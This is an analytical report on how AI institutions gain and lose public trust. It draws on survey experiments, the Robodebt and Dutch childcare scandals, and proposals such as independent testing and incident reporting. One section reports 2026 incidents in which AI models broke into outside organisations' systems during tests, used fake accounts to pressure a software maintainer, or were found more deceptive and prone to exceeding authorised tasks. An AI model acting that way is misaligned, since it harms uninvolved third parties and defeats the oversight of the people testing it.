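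After each description, people answered questions about their trust in government and whether they felt the public was losing control over important decisions. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.7 | 5.4 |
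| AI, benefits and poor contestability | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| AI, benefits and poor assessability | 2.7 | 5.4 |

People who read only about the benefits trusted the government more, but also felt less in control. Those who read about any of the three problems trusted it less than those who read about people doing the work. The share who felt a loss of control was 45% in the human version and 82% in the dependency version. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

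Wuttke and colleagues planned to compare every version with the human one. Comparing the problem versions with the benefits version shows the effect of the added paragraph more clearly, because the rest of the text is the same. In this comparison, adding one paragraph about problems lowered trust by about a point, twice as much as the benefits had raised it.

The rise in trust may have little to do with AI. In the human version, tax officials are slow and make mistakes, welfare claims take weeks, and tired judges give inconsistent decisions. Nobody read about a well-run office with enough human staff, so people may have been welcoming faster refunds rather than AI. One of the two trust questions also asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and people who had just read about quick decisions had an obvious reason to agree.

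The warnings have a similar weakness, because people read worrying language before they were asked about their worries. The paragraph on dependency in tax administration describes an authority "at the mercy of the AI system" after it laid off its experts. The paragraph on contestability describes a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus" in which "an anonymous machine" makes the most important decisions. People were then asked whether "anonymous forces" controlled their lives. They were reacting to a vivid account of a system that had already gone wrong, and a calmer description of the same problem would probably have had a smaller effect.

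The experiment also had no version in which human officials kept their reasons secret and ignored appeals, so it can't show whether people object to unaccountable AI in particular or to any unaccountable office.

The effect on trust varied more across the three cases than the averages suggest. All three warnings clearly lowered trust in the tax and bail cases. In the welfare case, only the warning about assessability clearly lowered it, and the declines after the other two could have been due to chance. The feeling of lost control rose by at least a point after every warning in all three cases.

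### "Failure by success"

Wuttke and colleagues use these results to support an argument they call "failure by success". A government starts by giving AI routine work, and the public likes the faster service. This encourages the government to extend AI to more decisions and cut staff. It gradually loses the ability to check the AI, replace it or hear appeals properly. When people notice, they lose trust in the government and turn against the AI that had made the service popular.

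The experiment tests only the last step, and only partly. Immediately after reading about the problems, people trusted the government less. The experiment doesn't show that successful AI leads governments to cut too many staff, that the public will notice, or that lower trust will last. Nobody in the study experienced a good AI service and later learned what was wrong with it. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their warnings an approximation of what people may learn in future.

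A simple calculation shows how much depends on the public noticing. Suppose a share *k* of the public knows about the dependency problem and has an average trust score of 2.7, while everyone else has heard only about the benefits and has a score of 3.7. Average trust is then:

3.7 − 1.0 × *k*

Average trust falls below the human version's 3.2 once more than half the public knows. Until then, a government that looked only at average trust would think its AI programme was succeeding. The feeling of lost control would be a better early warning, because it was already higher when people had read only about the benefits.

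Real opinion may change differently. People might forget a news story within weeks, or get used to AI decisions as they got used to cash machines. They might also react more strongly to losing their own benefits than to reading about an imaginary claimant. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after their local office adopted AI, and compare them with people whose office didn't.

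The closest available evidence shows that people don't always accept AI more as they become familiar with it. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares a survey of about 1,500 Swiss people in early 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, with a survey of a similar number in summer 2023, after the release. The share who wanted people alone to make decisions rose from 18% to 26%, and the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations surveyed.

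This fits part of the "failure by success" argument, because people became warier as AI became more capable and better known. But the surveys weren't an experiment, so ChatGPT may not have caused the change. Swiss news coverage of AI also grew greatly, and people may have been reacting to that. The surveys ended in 2023, before most people had much experience of AI making decisions about them.

### AI that assists and AI that decides

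Keeping a person involved is a common suggestion for making AI decisions more acceptable, but Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* that there was little evidence on whether it works.

In an early test published in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people in Germany to judge one of three ways of dividing up the European Union's budget: politicians decided alone, AI decided alone, or AI made proposals and politicians decided. The main result, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, was that people saw AI as more legitimate when it supported human decisions than when it replaced them.

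People who read that AI decided alone gave lower scores than those who read that politicians decided alone on all three sources of legitimacy: having a say, the fairness of the process, and the results. When AI only advised, the scores for process and results were about the same as for politicians alone, but the score for having a say was still lower. Politicians deciding alone scored only 1.9 out of 5 on having a say.

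*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) found much the same in a study of 1,205 Germans and a more realistic decision, where to put wind turbines. Either a citizens' council or AI chose possible sites, and officials made the final decision in both versions. People rated the AI version about 0.2 points lower, out of 5, for having a say. They showed no detectable difference in how fair and appropriate they thought the process was, and the sample was large enough to rule out a gap of much more than 0.1 points.

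The lower score for having a say may have nothing to do with AI. People met to discuss the turbines in the citizens' council but not in the AI process, which used data on whether local people would accept them. Most planning offices don't have such a council, so AI might score better against their usual process. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their result as a comparison of two whole arrangements.

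They also tested whether an emergency makes people more willing to accept AI. Some respondents read a quotation from Germany's economics minister describing energy as a weapon, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The quotation did not significantly change their judgement of either version. But many respondents already connected energy with national security, so it may have told them little new. Still, the result gives governments no reason to think declaring an emergency will win support for AI decisions.

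Three British studies in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector* (2024) also found that people wanted AI to advise politicians, citizens and experts, but to have considerably less weight in the decision than any of them. An office where staff approve nearly everything the AI recommends would not satisfy this preference, even if the AI officially only gave advice.

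Most of these people were judging a system they had only read about. *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real use by having 43 people try a simulated self-service kiosk. Their ratings did not differ significantly with the importance of the decision or the division of work between people and AI, although in interviews they said they valued meaningful human involvement. With only 43 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. People may also care more about human involvement when a researcher asks about it than when they are trying to get something done.

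### Acceptance of human review that may not work

In the German experiments, people read that politicians or officials made the final decision, but they had no way to find out how carefully. Human approval can be a formality, as in the tax version about contestability in Wuttke and colleagues' experiment. There, a human auditor must officially sign every assessment, but after staff cuts the remaining auditors approve most of them without review. An official who has to sign 200 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each on average.

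The German results suggest that many people would accept such a system if it were described, truthfully, as "AI proposes and a person decides". The British results suggest that they would trust it much less once they knew how the review worked. Their initial approval would depend on a protection that didn't exist, as with the welfare office that falsely promised a caseworker's review.

People can also reject a system that would treat them better. If AI did make bail decisions more consistent, a defendant could be worse off with a tired judge, even if the public felt more comfortable with one. Researchers could test whether acceptance depends on quality by giving people real figures for how often the AI is wrong and how many of its errors the human reviewer catches. If people accept a reviewer who catches 2% of errors as readily as one who catches 60%, they are accepting the presence of a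 person, and an office could satisfy them with a reviewer who catches few errors.

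## How do AI institutions lose public trust?

Public support for an automated system can depend on a protection that doesn't work, such as a human check that nobody carries out properly. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal show how automated systems can then help officials demand money from people who owe little or nothing. Neither case involved advanced AI, but both are useful because official inquiries questioned witnesses and read internal documents, whereas most of the public evidence about AI companies' failures in 2026 comes from the companies.

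### Robodebt

Australia pays income support by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began using yearly income figures from the tax office to look for people who had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the system spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the department asked for evidence. It demanded repayment from people who couldn't show that they had reported correctly.

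Averaging fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and then earns A$2,000 in each of the other 13. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so her average is A$1,000 a fortnight. She truthfully reported no income while she was on benefits, but the system would infer that she had hidden:

13 × A$1,000 = A$13,000

She might then need payslips from years before, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year.

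A clerk could have made the same mistake by hand, but far less often. The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The amount recovered is smaller partly because many people never paid everything demanded of them. SBS reported that some victims went hungry and that others died by suicide.

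*Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a 'red flag' for watchdog* (InDaily, 2023) describes how a sharp rise in complaints led the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, to investigate the robodebt scheme in early 2017. The Ombudsman found flaws but concluded that the scheme was operating within the law, and the government used the report to defend it. The scheme continued until the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful.

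Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with social security law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official intentionally misled another department in 2015 while preparing the proposal for ministers, and that a second intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the proposal's development. Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes an earlier Royal Commission, which described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

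Concealment also affected compensation. Victims received about A$112 million in 2022 under a first settlement, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Two victims challenged it, and the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) sets out their argument that their side had settled without important evidence, which emerged only at the Royal Commission. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million, with the government admitting no liability.

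Robodebt is strong evidence that an agency can harm many people and mislead the body meant to protect them. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the calculation was simple enough for any official to check. An agency using a model that nobody fully understands might cause similar harm without anyone lying.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority came closer to using AI. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, describes a self-learning model that picked out suspicious benefit applications using several dozen indicators. Staff then checked the selected applications by hand. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the data protection authority later judged this use of nationality discriminatory.

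Much of the harm came from what officials did next. If parents had not paid all of their own share of the childcare costs, the tax authority could cancel their entire allowance. For example, a hypothetical parent who received €9,600 and left €100 of her own share unpaid would owe the full €9,600. If officials suspected malice or gross negligence, they would also refuse her a personal repayment plan, and she would have to pay €400 a month for two years. The tax authority sometimes stopped the allowances of a whole group of parents before investigating any of them.

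Parliament had passed the benefits law without a general hardship clause. The cabinet had argued, in effect, that the tax authority should run like a machine and that exceptions would get in the way. From 2013, managers also had a financial reason to find errors, because the authority received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup it every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits.

Officials warned in 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who didn't know the rules, and victims wrote to the responsible minister that year and the next. In 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on several hundred families, but the government treated their case as isolated. The courts upheld the "all or nothing" approach until October 2019. Parliament repeatedly received incomplete or late information. The Loop's *The Dutch government has been rocked by scandal* reports that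 officials often blacked out pages of the internal memos they released.

Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, though this figure doesn't show how many would otherwise have stayed at home. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed the cabinet, parliament and the courts, and warned that "it could happen again tomorrow".

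The compensation also went wrong, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The government paid 44,000 people at least €30,000 each. Sources told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them were not victims, which would mean at least €600 million in mistaken payments. Officials had decided to believe parents who said they never received a warning letter, and the sources say senior staff ignored evidence to the contrary because they feared being accused of unfairness again. The ministry replied that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. If the sources are right, the government again ignored its own officials' warnings, which was one of its mistakes in the original scandal.

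Parliament had left risk profiles out of the 2020 inquiry's remit, so the inquiry can't show how much of the harm the risk model caused. It gives much better evidence about the rigid law, the mass checks and the ignored complaints.

### What the scandals did to trust

Kanne and Driessen (2021), in *Vertrouwen in overheid na drie grote kwesties*, surveyed 1,448 Dutch adults in March 2021, soon after the cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. Although 71% said the scandal had damaged their trust in government, 53% still trusted it, and 49% trusted members of parliament, up from 43% in 2018. People who say a scandal has lowered their trust may partly be expressing anger about it, so a better test is to ask the same trust question before and after a scandal.

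Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in Parliament at 10-year low* provides such a series.

| Quarter | Trust in parliament | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | 37.8% | The minister responsible for taxation resigned |
| Early 2020 | 43.7% | Last reading before the pandemic |
| Late 2020 | 58.3% | The inquiry published *Unprecedented injustice* |
| Early 2021 | 53.3% | The cabinet resigned and the country held an election |
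| Spring 2021 | 41.0% | Talks to form a new government stalled |
| Late 2022 | 25.0% | Lowest level since the series began in 2012 |

Trust fell by 17 points in the six months after the inquiry reported, but most of that fall reversed a 15-point rise early in the pandemic. The scandal probably played some part. *Burgerperspectieven 2021* (Miltenburg, den Ridder and colleagues, 2021) found that people often explained their loss of trust by citing the stalled talks and the scandal's political aftermath. The pandemic is a rival explanation. *Een longitudinale studie naar het afgenomen vertrouwen gedurende de coronapandemie* (Snel, Engbersen and colleagues) found that trust in the government fell from 69% to 29% in the pandemic's first year and a half.

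The public also didn't blame everyone the inquiries blamed. Both inquiries criticised the courts, yet 77% of people trusted the judiciary in 2022, up slightly from a decade earlier.

National polls can hardly detect how the scandal changed its victims' trust in the government. The 44,000 people who received compensation are about 0.3% of Dutch adults, so even if all of them had gone from trusting the government to distrusting it, the national figure would have fallen by only 0.3 percentage points. In *Motie van de leden Azarkan en Van Raan* (2021), two members of parliament asked the government to measure affected parents' trust every quarter, which would show the scandal's effect on them much better than national polls do.

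The OECD's *Trust levels and drivers of trust in Australian public institutions* shows that trust in the federal government rose from 38% in late 2021 to 46% in late 2023, even as the Royal Commission was exposing Robodebt. The OECD suggests that the 2022 election, which brought in a new government, may have helped. People could condemn Robodebt and credit the new government for investigating it.

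Trust in Centrelink, the benefits service that ran Robodebt, was 63% in 2023, the lowest of 17 public services, according to Government News. The child support and disability insurance services also ranked near the bottom, so difficult claims may explain part of the result. By 2025, Centrelink was among five services where trust or satisfaction had risen by more than five points, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services* (2025). Australians who reported growing trust in public services mostly cited their own experience, such as shorter waits and more helpful staff. An essay from the Australian Academy of the Humanities plausibly argues that Robodebt damaged trust in government and in AI, particularly among people who depend on welfare, though these national figures can't test that claim.

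### The AI companies' failures of 2026

Anthropic disclosed between 30 July and 9 September 2026 that its Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems in four incidents during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company said the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It still judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real, though it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

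A public body, the UK's AI Security Institute, had a similar failure. During a test it ran in July, a Claude model acted against a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), published by the institute, says that no harm resulted. But when researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often, so confusion about the simulation can't fully explain that model's behaviour. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute had chosen to run the test with internet access, which makes the incident awkward for anyone who hopes independent experts will win the trust that companies lack.

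The companies published much of this themselves, but the outside organisations never agreed to take part in a test. The public evidence doesn't yet show whether the companies disclosed every incident they knew about.

Warnings also came from staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls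 and that it slows down when necessary.

People who resign usually give up pay and influence, which is good evidence that their warnings are sincere. It doesn't prove that the warnings are right, and a few departures don't show what most staff think. The sincerity of employees who stay is harder to judge, because their income may depend on the company's success.

OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Supporters can say that the safety process worked, while critics can ask why training had produced such a model. In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2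 Astra, which it said scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But outsiders would need the shelved model's scores on the same tests to judge how much OpenAI had fixed.

Governments are now questioning AI companies too. In October the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be expensive and force it to change its models. The European Commission was still assessing both companies' answers in early December. Being under investigation doesn't mean a company did anything wrong. Robodebt also shows that an early clearance isn't conclusive if the investigators depend on what the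 institution chooses to tell them.

### Data centres and local consent

People can turn against AI companies without any accident or deception. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents of data centres cited electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution.

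For example, if a data centre needed $60 million of new power lines and the local utility spread the cost evenly across its 100,000 customers, each would pay $600, including people who never use AI. If the company paid instead, customers would owe nothing. The benefits go to users everywhere, so residents would have a reason to object even if the data centre worked perfectly and its owner was honest.

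These votes are better evidence of local opposition than a poll would be, because they had consequences. They don't represent the whole country, since measures probably reach the ballot mostly where people are already worried. They also don't show that voters distrust AI itself, since someone can use a chatbot every day and still refuse to pay for its electricity.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (July 2026) calls bans on new data centres blunt and reactive. The institute wants governments to adopt AI with confidence, and it argues that the backlash partly reflects doubts about whether they can manage such a large change. It also accepts that people's worries about energy bills are real whether or not data centres caused the increases. A ban may be a clumsy way to settle who pays for a power line, but a town may reasonably use one if it has no other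 way to influence the terms of a data centre project.

People who feel they have a say in what the government does are more likely to trust it. In the OECD's Australian survey, 70% of people who felt they had a say trusted the government, compared with 18% of those who didn't. Part of this gap may exist because people who already like a government are more willing to believe that it listens to them.

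### How the mechanisms differ

Harm without redress falls heavily on a small group, so an institution can ruin thousands of lives without losing much support nationally. When the institution conceals the harm, people who were never at risk lose trust in it too, because they learn that they can't rely on what it says about anything else. Concealment also delays redress, as the second Robodebt settlement shows.

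When an institution breaks a promise, people can judge it by the standard it set for itself. In late 2013 the Dutch cabinet told parliament that deliberate fraud and honest mistakes were different and that officials should respond proportionately, while the tax authority's harsh approach was in full force. AI companies that publish detailed safety commitments take a similar risk. A company that makes no commitments avoids that risk, but it doesn't deserve more trust as a result.

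People can lose trust in an institution but keep using it because they have no alternative. Robodebt's victims, for example, couldn't take their claims to another government. The same may become true of AI if employers, schools and hospitals all use the same few models. People who can't leave have to complain, appeal or vote instead, so an institution that tracks only how many people use it will notice the loss of trust late.

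Nobody has shown which mechanism damages trust most. In their British experiment, Wuttke and colleagues found similar drops in trust for the three problems they tested, but they didn't test concealment or unfair burdens.

### Does disclosure cost more trust than the failure?

People can't lose trust over a failure they never hear about, so disclosing one nearly always lowers trust at first. But an institution also has to consider whether people would react even worse if somebody else exposed the failure later. Psychologists have studied this in mock trials, where damaging information did less harm when a person's own side revealed it first (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993, *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*).

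The kind of failure also affects whether an apology restores trust. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues asked people to judge a job applicant accused of past misconduct. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was of incompetence, but a denial worked better when it was of dishonesty. Denial worked worse if evidence of guilt emerged afterwards. An AI company therefore has an incentive to describe a break-in as a configuration mistake, while critics who call the company reckless are questioning its integrity. Both studies tested reactions to individuals in brief, artificial situations, so they are only a rough guide to how people judge companies with repeated incidents.

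A simple calculation shows when an institution that cares only about its reputation would stay silent. Suppose disclosing a failure costs it 4 points of trust, and later exposure would cost 10. If *p* is the chance of exposure, silence has the higher expected cost when:

10 × *p* > 4

So the institution would disclose the failure if it thought the chance of exposure was above 40%, and hide it otherwise. Employees who are willing to resign and speak publicly make exposure more likely, which gives their employers a selfish reason to be honest. The calculation leaves out the victims, who may need to know about the failure even if it would otherwise stay hidden.

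### Did the incidents of 2026 destroy trust?

Opinion data from autumn 2026 doesn't support the claim that incidents destroy trust. In Navigator's polls, AI became a higher political priority for Americans between August and October. AI's net favourability didn't fall between September and October and may have recovered, though the change could be chance.

The first disclosures came on 30 July, so the September figure may already have reflected some damage. Favourability among Republicans had returned close to its December 2025 level by October, which is consistent with a temporary dip. But results for smaller groups fluctuate, and there were also resignations and a shelved model in September. The polls can't show which event, if any, caused the dip.

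People can also like AI without trusting the companies that make it, so someone who finds chatbots useful may still conclude from the break-ins that their makers are careless. Most Americans already had little or no confidence in the companies in February, so many had little trust left to lose. The break-ins also did most Americans no direct harm, unlike a debt notice or a higher electricity bill.

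Pew could measure any change in trust by repeating its February question in the same words, but the change would also reflect other events in 2026, including job losses and the fights over data centres. To isolate the effect of the incidents, Pew could describe them to a random half of respondents before asking the question. It could tell half of that group that the company had disclosed the incidents itself, and the other half that a journalist had exposed them.

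## How could AI institutions earn public trust?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks institutions that have lost public trust should ask how to deserve it instead of asking, as they usually do, how to get more of it. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) gives the example of Bernie Madoff, who got away with defrauding hundreds of people of billions of dollars for almost two decades. His clients already trusted him, and more trust would only have let him steal more. O'Neill and Bardrick therefore want to focus on whether an institution is trustworthy in the specific matter people rely on it for. For example, a company might deserve trust to summarise a contract accurately but not to decide when its next model is safe to release.

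Polls do little to show whether AI institutions have earned public trust. Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on trust and audit, contrasts attitudes, which are uniform feelings towards a whole group, with judgements, which distinguish between cases. People can misplace both trust and suspicion, so even a steep rise in trust wouldn't show that AI companies had earned it.

A campaign that raises trust without improving conduct can do real harm. Suppose two AI symptom checkers have 10,000 potential users each. The good one saves each user £20 on average, while the bad one costs each user £60 in missed or needless treatment. An advertising campaign raises the use of both from 40% to 60%. The good tool's 2,000 new users gain £40,000 and the bad tool's lose £120,000, so the campaign leaves people £80,000 worse off. Now suppose the health service publishes both tools' error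 rates instead. Use of the good one rises to 60% and use of the bad one falls to 10%, which makes people better off by:

2,000 × £20 + 3,000 × £60 = £220,000

Average use has fallen from 40% to 35%, and a pollster might well report that the public was losing faith in AI.

Too much distrust also does harm when people act on it, though O'Neill suspected that much of it was talk. In her 2002 lectures, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Onora O'Neill*, she pointed out that people who say they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations and are cross about delays. But after a fraudulent 1998 study linked the MMR vaccine to autism, the share of English toddlers who had the vaccine fell from about 92% to 80%, even though it was as safe as before, and measles later returned. Patients could similarly refuse an AI tool that reads scans well, so institutions have good reason to tell the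 public what they do well.

A useful test of a disclosure is whether it could have lowered trust if the facts had been bad. Published error rates pass this test, unlike advertisements. Publishing more documents is not enough to earn trust. O'Neill argued in *Trust and Transparency* that transparency destroys secrecy but may not limit deception, and a company can publish hundreds of pages about a model without outsiders being able to check them.

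### Independent testing with power to stop a release

Outside testing gives people evidence from someone who doesn't profit from the product. If the tester can also block a release, the company has to fix a fault before it can sell the product.

Drug regulation is the best precedent. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, where Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept rejecting its safety data as inadequate. The drug was already on sale elsewhere and harmed more than 10,000 babies. The United States largely escaped, which is strong evidence that a veto can protect people. In 1962 Congress strengthened the FDA by requiring companies to prove that a new drug works.

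Approval can also make people trust a product too much. Schwartz and Woloshin (2011) surveyed nearly 3,000 American adults for *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* and found that 39% wrongly believed the FDA approves only extremely effective drugs, while 25% wrongly believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects. A short explanation helped people choose the drug with better evidence behind it. An AI regulator would likewise need to say plainly what it had tested an approved model for.

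Testing fails mainly when the tester stops being independent. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. AI regulators would be tempted to do the same, since AI companies have most of the expertise.

AI is also harder to test than a drug. A drug stays the same after the FDA approves it, but a company can update a model every few weeks and connect it to new tools. A trial measures a drug's effect on one disease, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Drug trials also often take years, and an AI model would be obsolete by then. A veto therefore makes most sense for a short list of severe dangers that testers can check for in weeks and check again after major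 updates.

California has taken a smaller step. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September. One sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. The other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on it from carrying out certain audits. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, complained that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards had settled. The laws regulate auditors but don't give them Kelsey's power to keep a product off the market. In Navigator Research's October poll, Americans most trusted independent experts to regulate AI, and those experts would have much more influence with a power like hers.

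### Incident reporting

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit high ground near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at TWA.

The US government responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and warns the industry. The aviation regulator also waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the person reported them within 10 days. It doesn't waive them for crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

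People have sent in well over a million reports, which have led to many warnings and fixes. Their overall effect is less certain. Deaths on American airlines fell sharply in the following decades, but aircraft also gained better engines and equipment that warns pilots of nearby terrain. Reporting fails if people expect punishment, and voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, because a rise may only mean that more people are reporting.

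AI developers could copy much of this. A neutral body could collect near misses, such as an agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed, and warn other developers without naming the company. But pilots have an unusually good reason to report danger because they are on the aircraft, while an AI company's staff may be far from the people their model harms. A plane crash is also obvious, unlike AI's part in many cyberattacks. And describing a weakness in a model could teach criminals to exploit it, whereas few people could misuse a report about a confusing runway sign.

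Confidentiality makes people more willing to report problems, but it also keeps the public from knowing which company to trust. Aviation addresses this by investigating accidents separately from confidential reports. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes its findings, and because it is independent of the agency that regulates airlines, it can criticise the regulator too. The AI break-ins of 2026 show why independent investigation matters, because most public accounts of them came from the organisations that had run the tests.

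### Explanation, appeal and compensation

People can forgive an institution for a mistake more easily if it tells them what happened and puts it right. An explanation helps a person find the mistake, an appeal can correct it, and compensation gives the institution a financial reason to avoid the next one.

In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault, without waiting for them to sue. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) reported that the average monthly rate of new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. This is encouraging for institutions that fear admitting errors will bring more claims. But the study covered one health system without a comparison group, and malpractice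 claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. Fewer lawsuits also may not mean more trust, since some patients may have just accepted the money.

Victims of AI often don't know that a computer was involved, which makes redress harder. In September 2026 the British parliament's human rights committee warned in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that gaps between regulators would leave people harmed by AI without redress. It also complained that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less powerful and less able to prevent harm. If a small employer's AI wrongly flags a worker for disciplinary action, the employer may have to pay for a fault it couldn't have detected or fixed.

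AI makes redress easier in one respect, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose a benefits office's AI wrongly refuses 1,000 people because it misreads one kind of payslip. If 5% appeal and all of them win, the office corrects 50 cases and leaves 950 people without their money. An appeal body with the power to order the office to find everyone affected by the same fault could get all 1,000 cases corrected.

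An office's AI system can write a convincing justification for a refusal even when that justification has little to do with how the system reached the decision. It is safer for the office to tell people which facts it used and what would have changed the result, so that they can check the facts themselves.

### Citizens' assemblies and public deliberation

In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose ordinary people partly at random, give them time and expert advice, and ask them for recommendations. The members have no political careers to protect, so other citizens may trust their judgement, or at least trust that nobody with a stake in the result wrote the recommendations.

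Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. The presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), describes how the organisers posted 16,200 invitations to random addresses, half of them to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, who volunteer less often. They received 1,170 replies, about 7%, and drew 60 people by lot to balance age, sex, region, language and background. They reserved about a third of the places for young people. Each member received €320, and the organisers paid for childcare and hotels. Only three people dropped out. Even so, only 10 members had no more than a lower secondary education, short of the target of about 13.

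The members spent three weekends in Brussels, where they tried out AI systems, questioned experts and wrote nine messages, nearly all of which drew only a few objections. They wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and suggested that a robot tax could help pay for retraining. They wanted schools to teach children to use AI critically, and human contact to remain part of services. They also wanted people in every profession to know enough to take over if AI failed in a cyberattack or power cut. They thought a few mostly foreign companies had too much power over AI. One member objected to making polluters pay for AI's environmental damage, because it was unclear whether the polluter was the developer or the user.

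The panel had little chance of influencing the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Negotiators had already agreed the text, and the European Parliament approved it on 13 March, after the panel's first weekend. Democracy Technologies reported that the organisers didn't intend the panel to debate particular legislation. The organisers also encouraged members to discuss how AI might develop instead of recommending what the EU should do. Ministers opened the panel and answered questions, and the Belgian foreign ministry's page *Citizen's panel on AI issues* presents the results. The members used their introduction to ask for follow-up, so they evidently had no firm promise of anything more.

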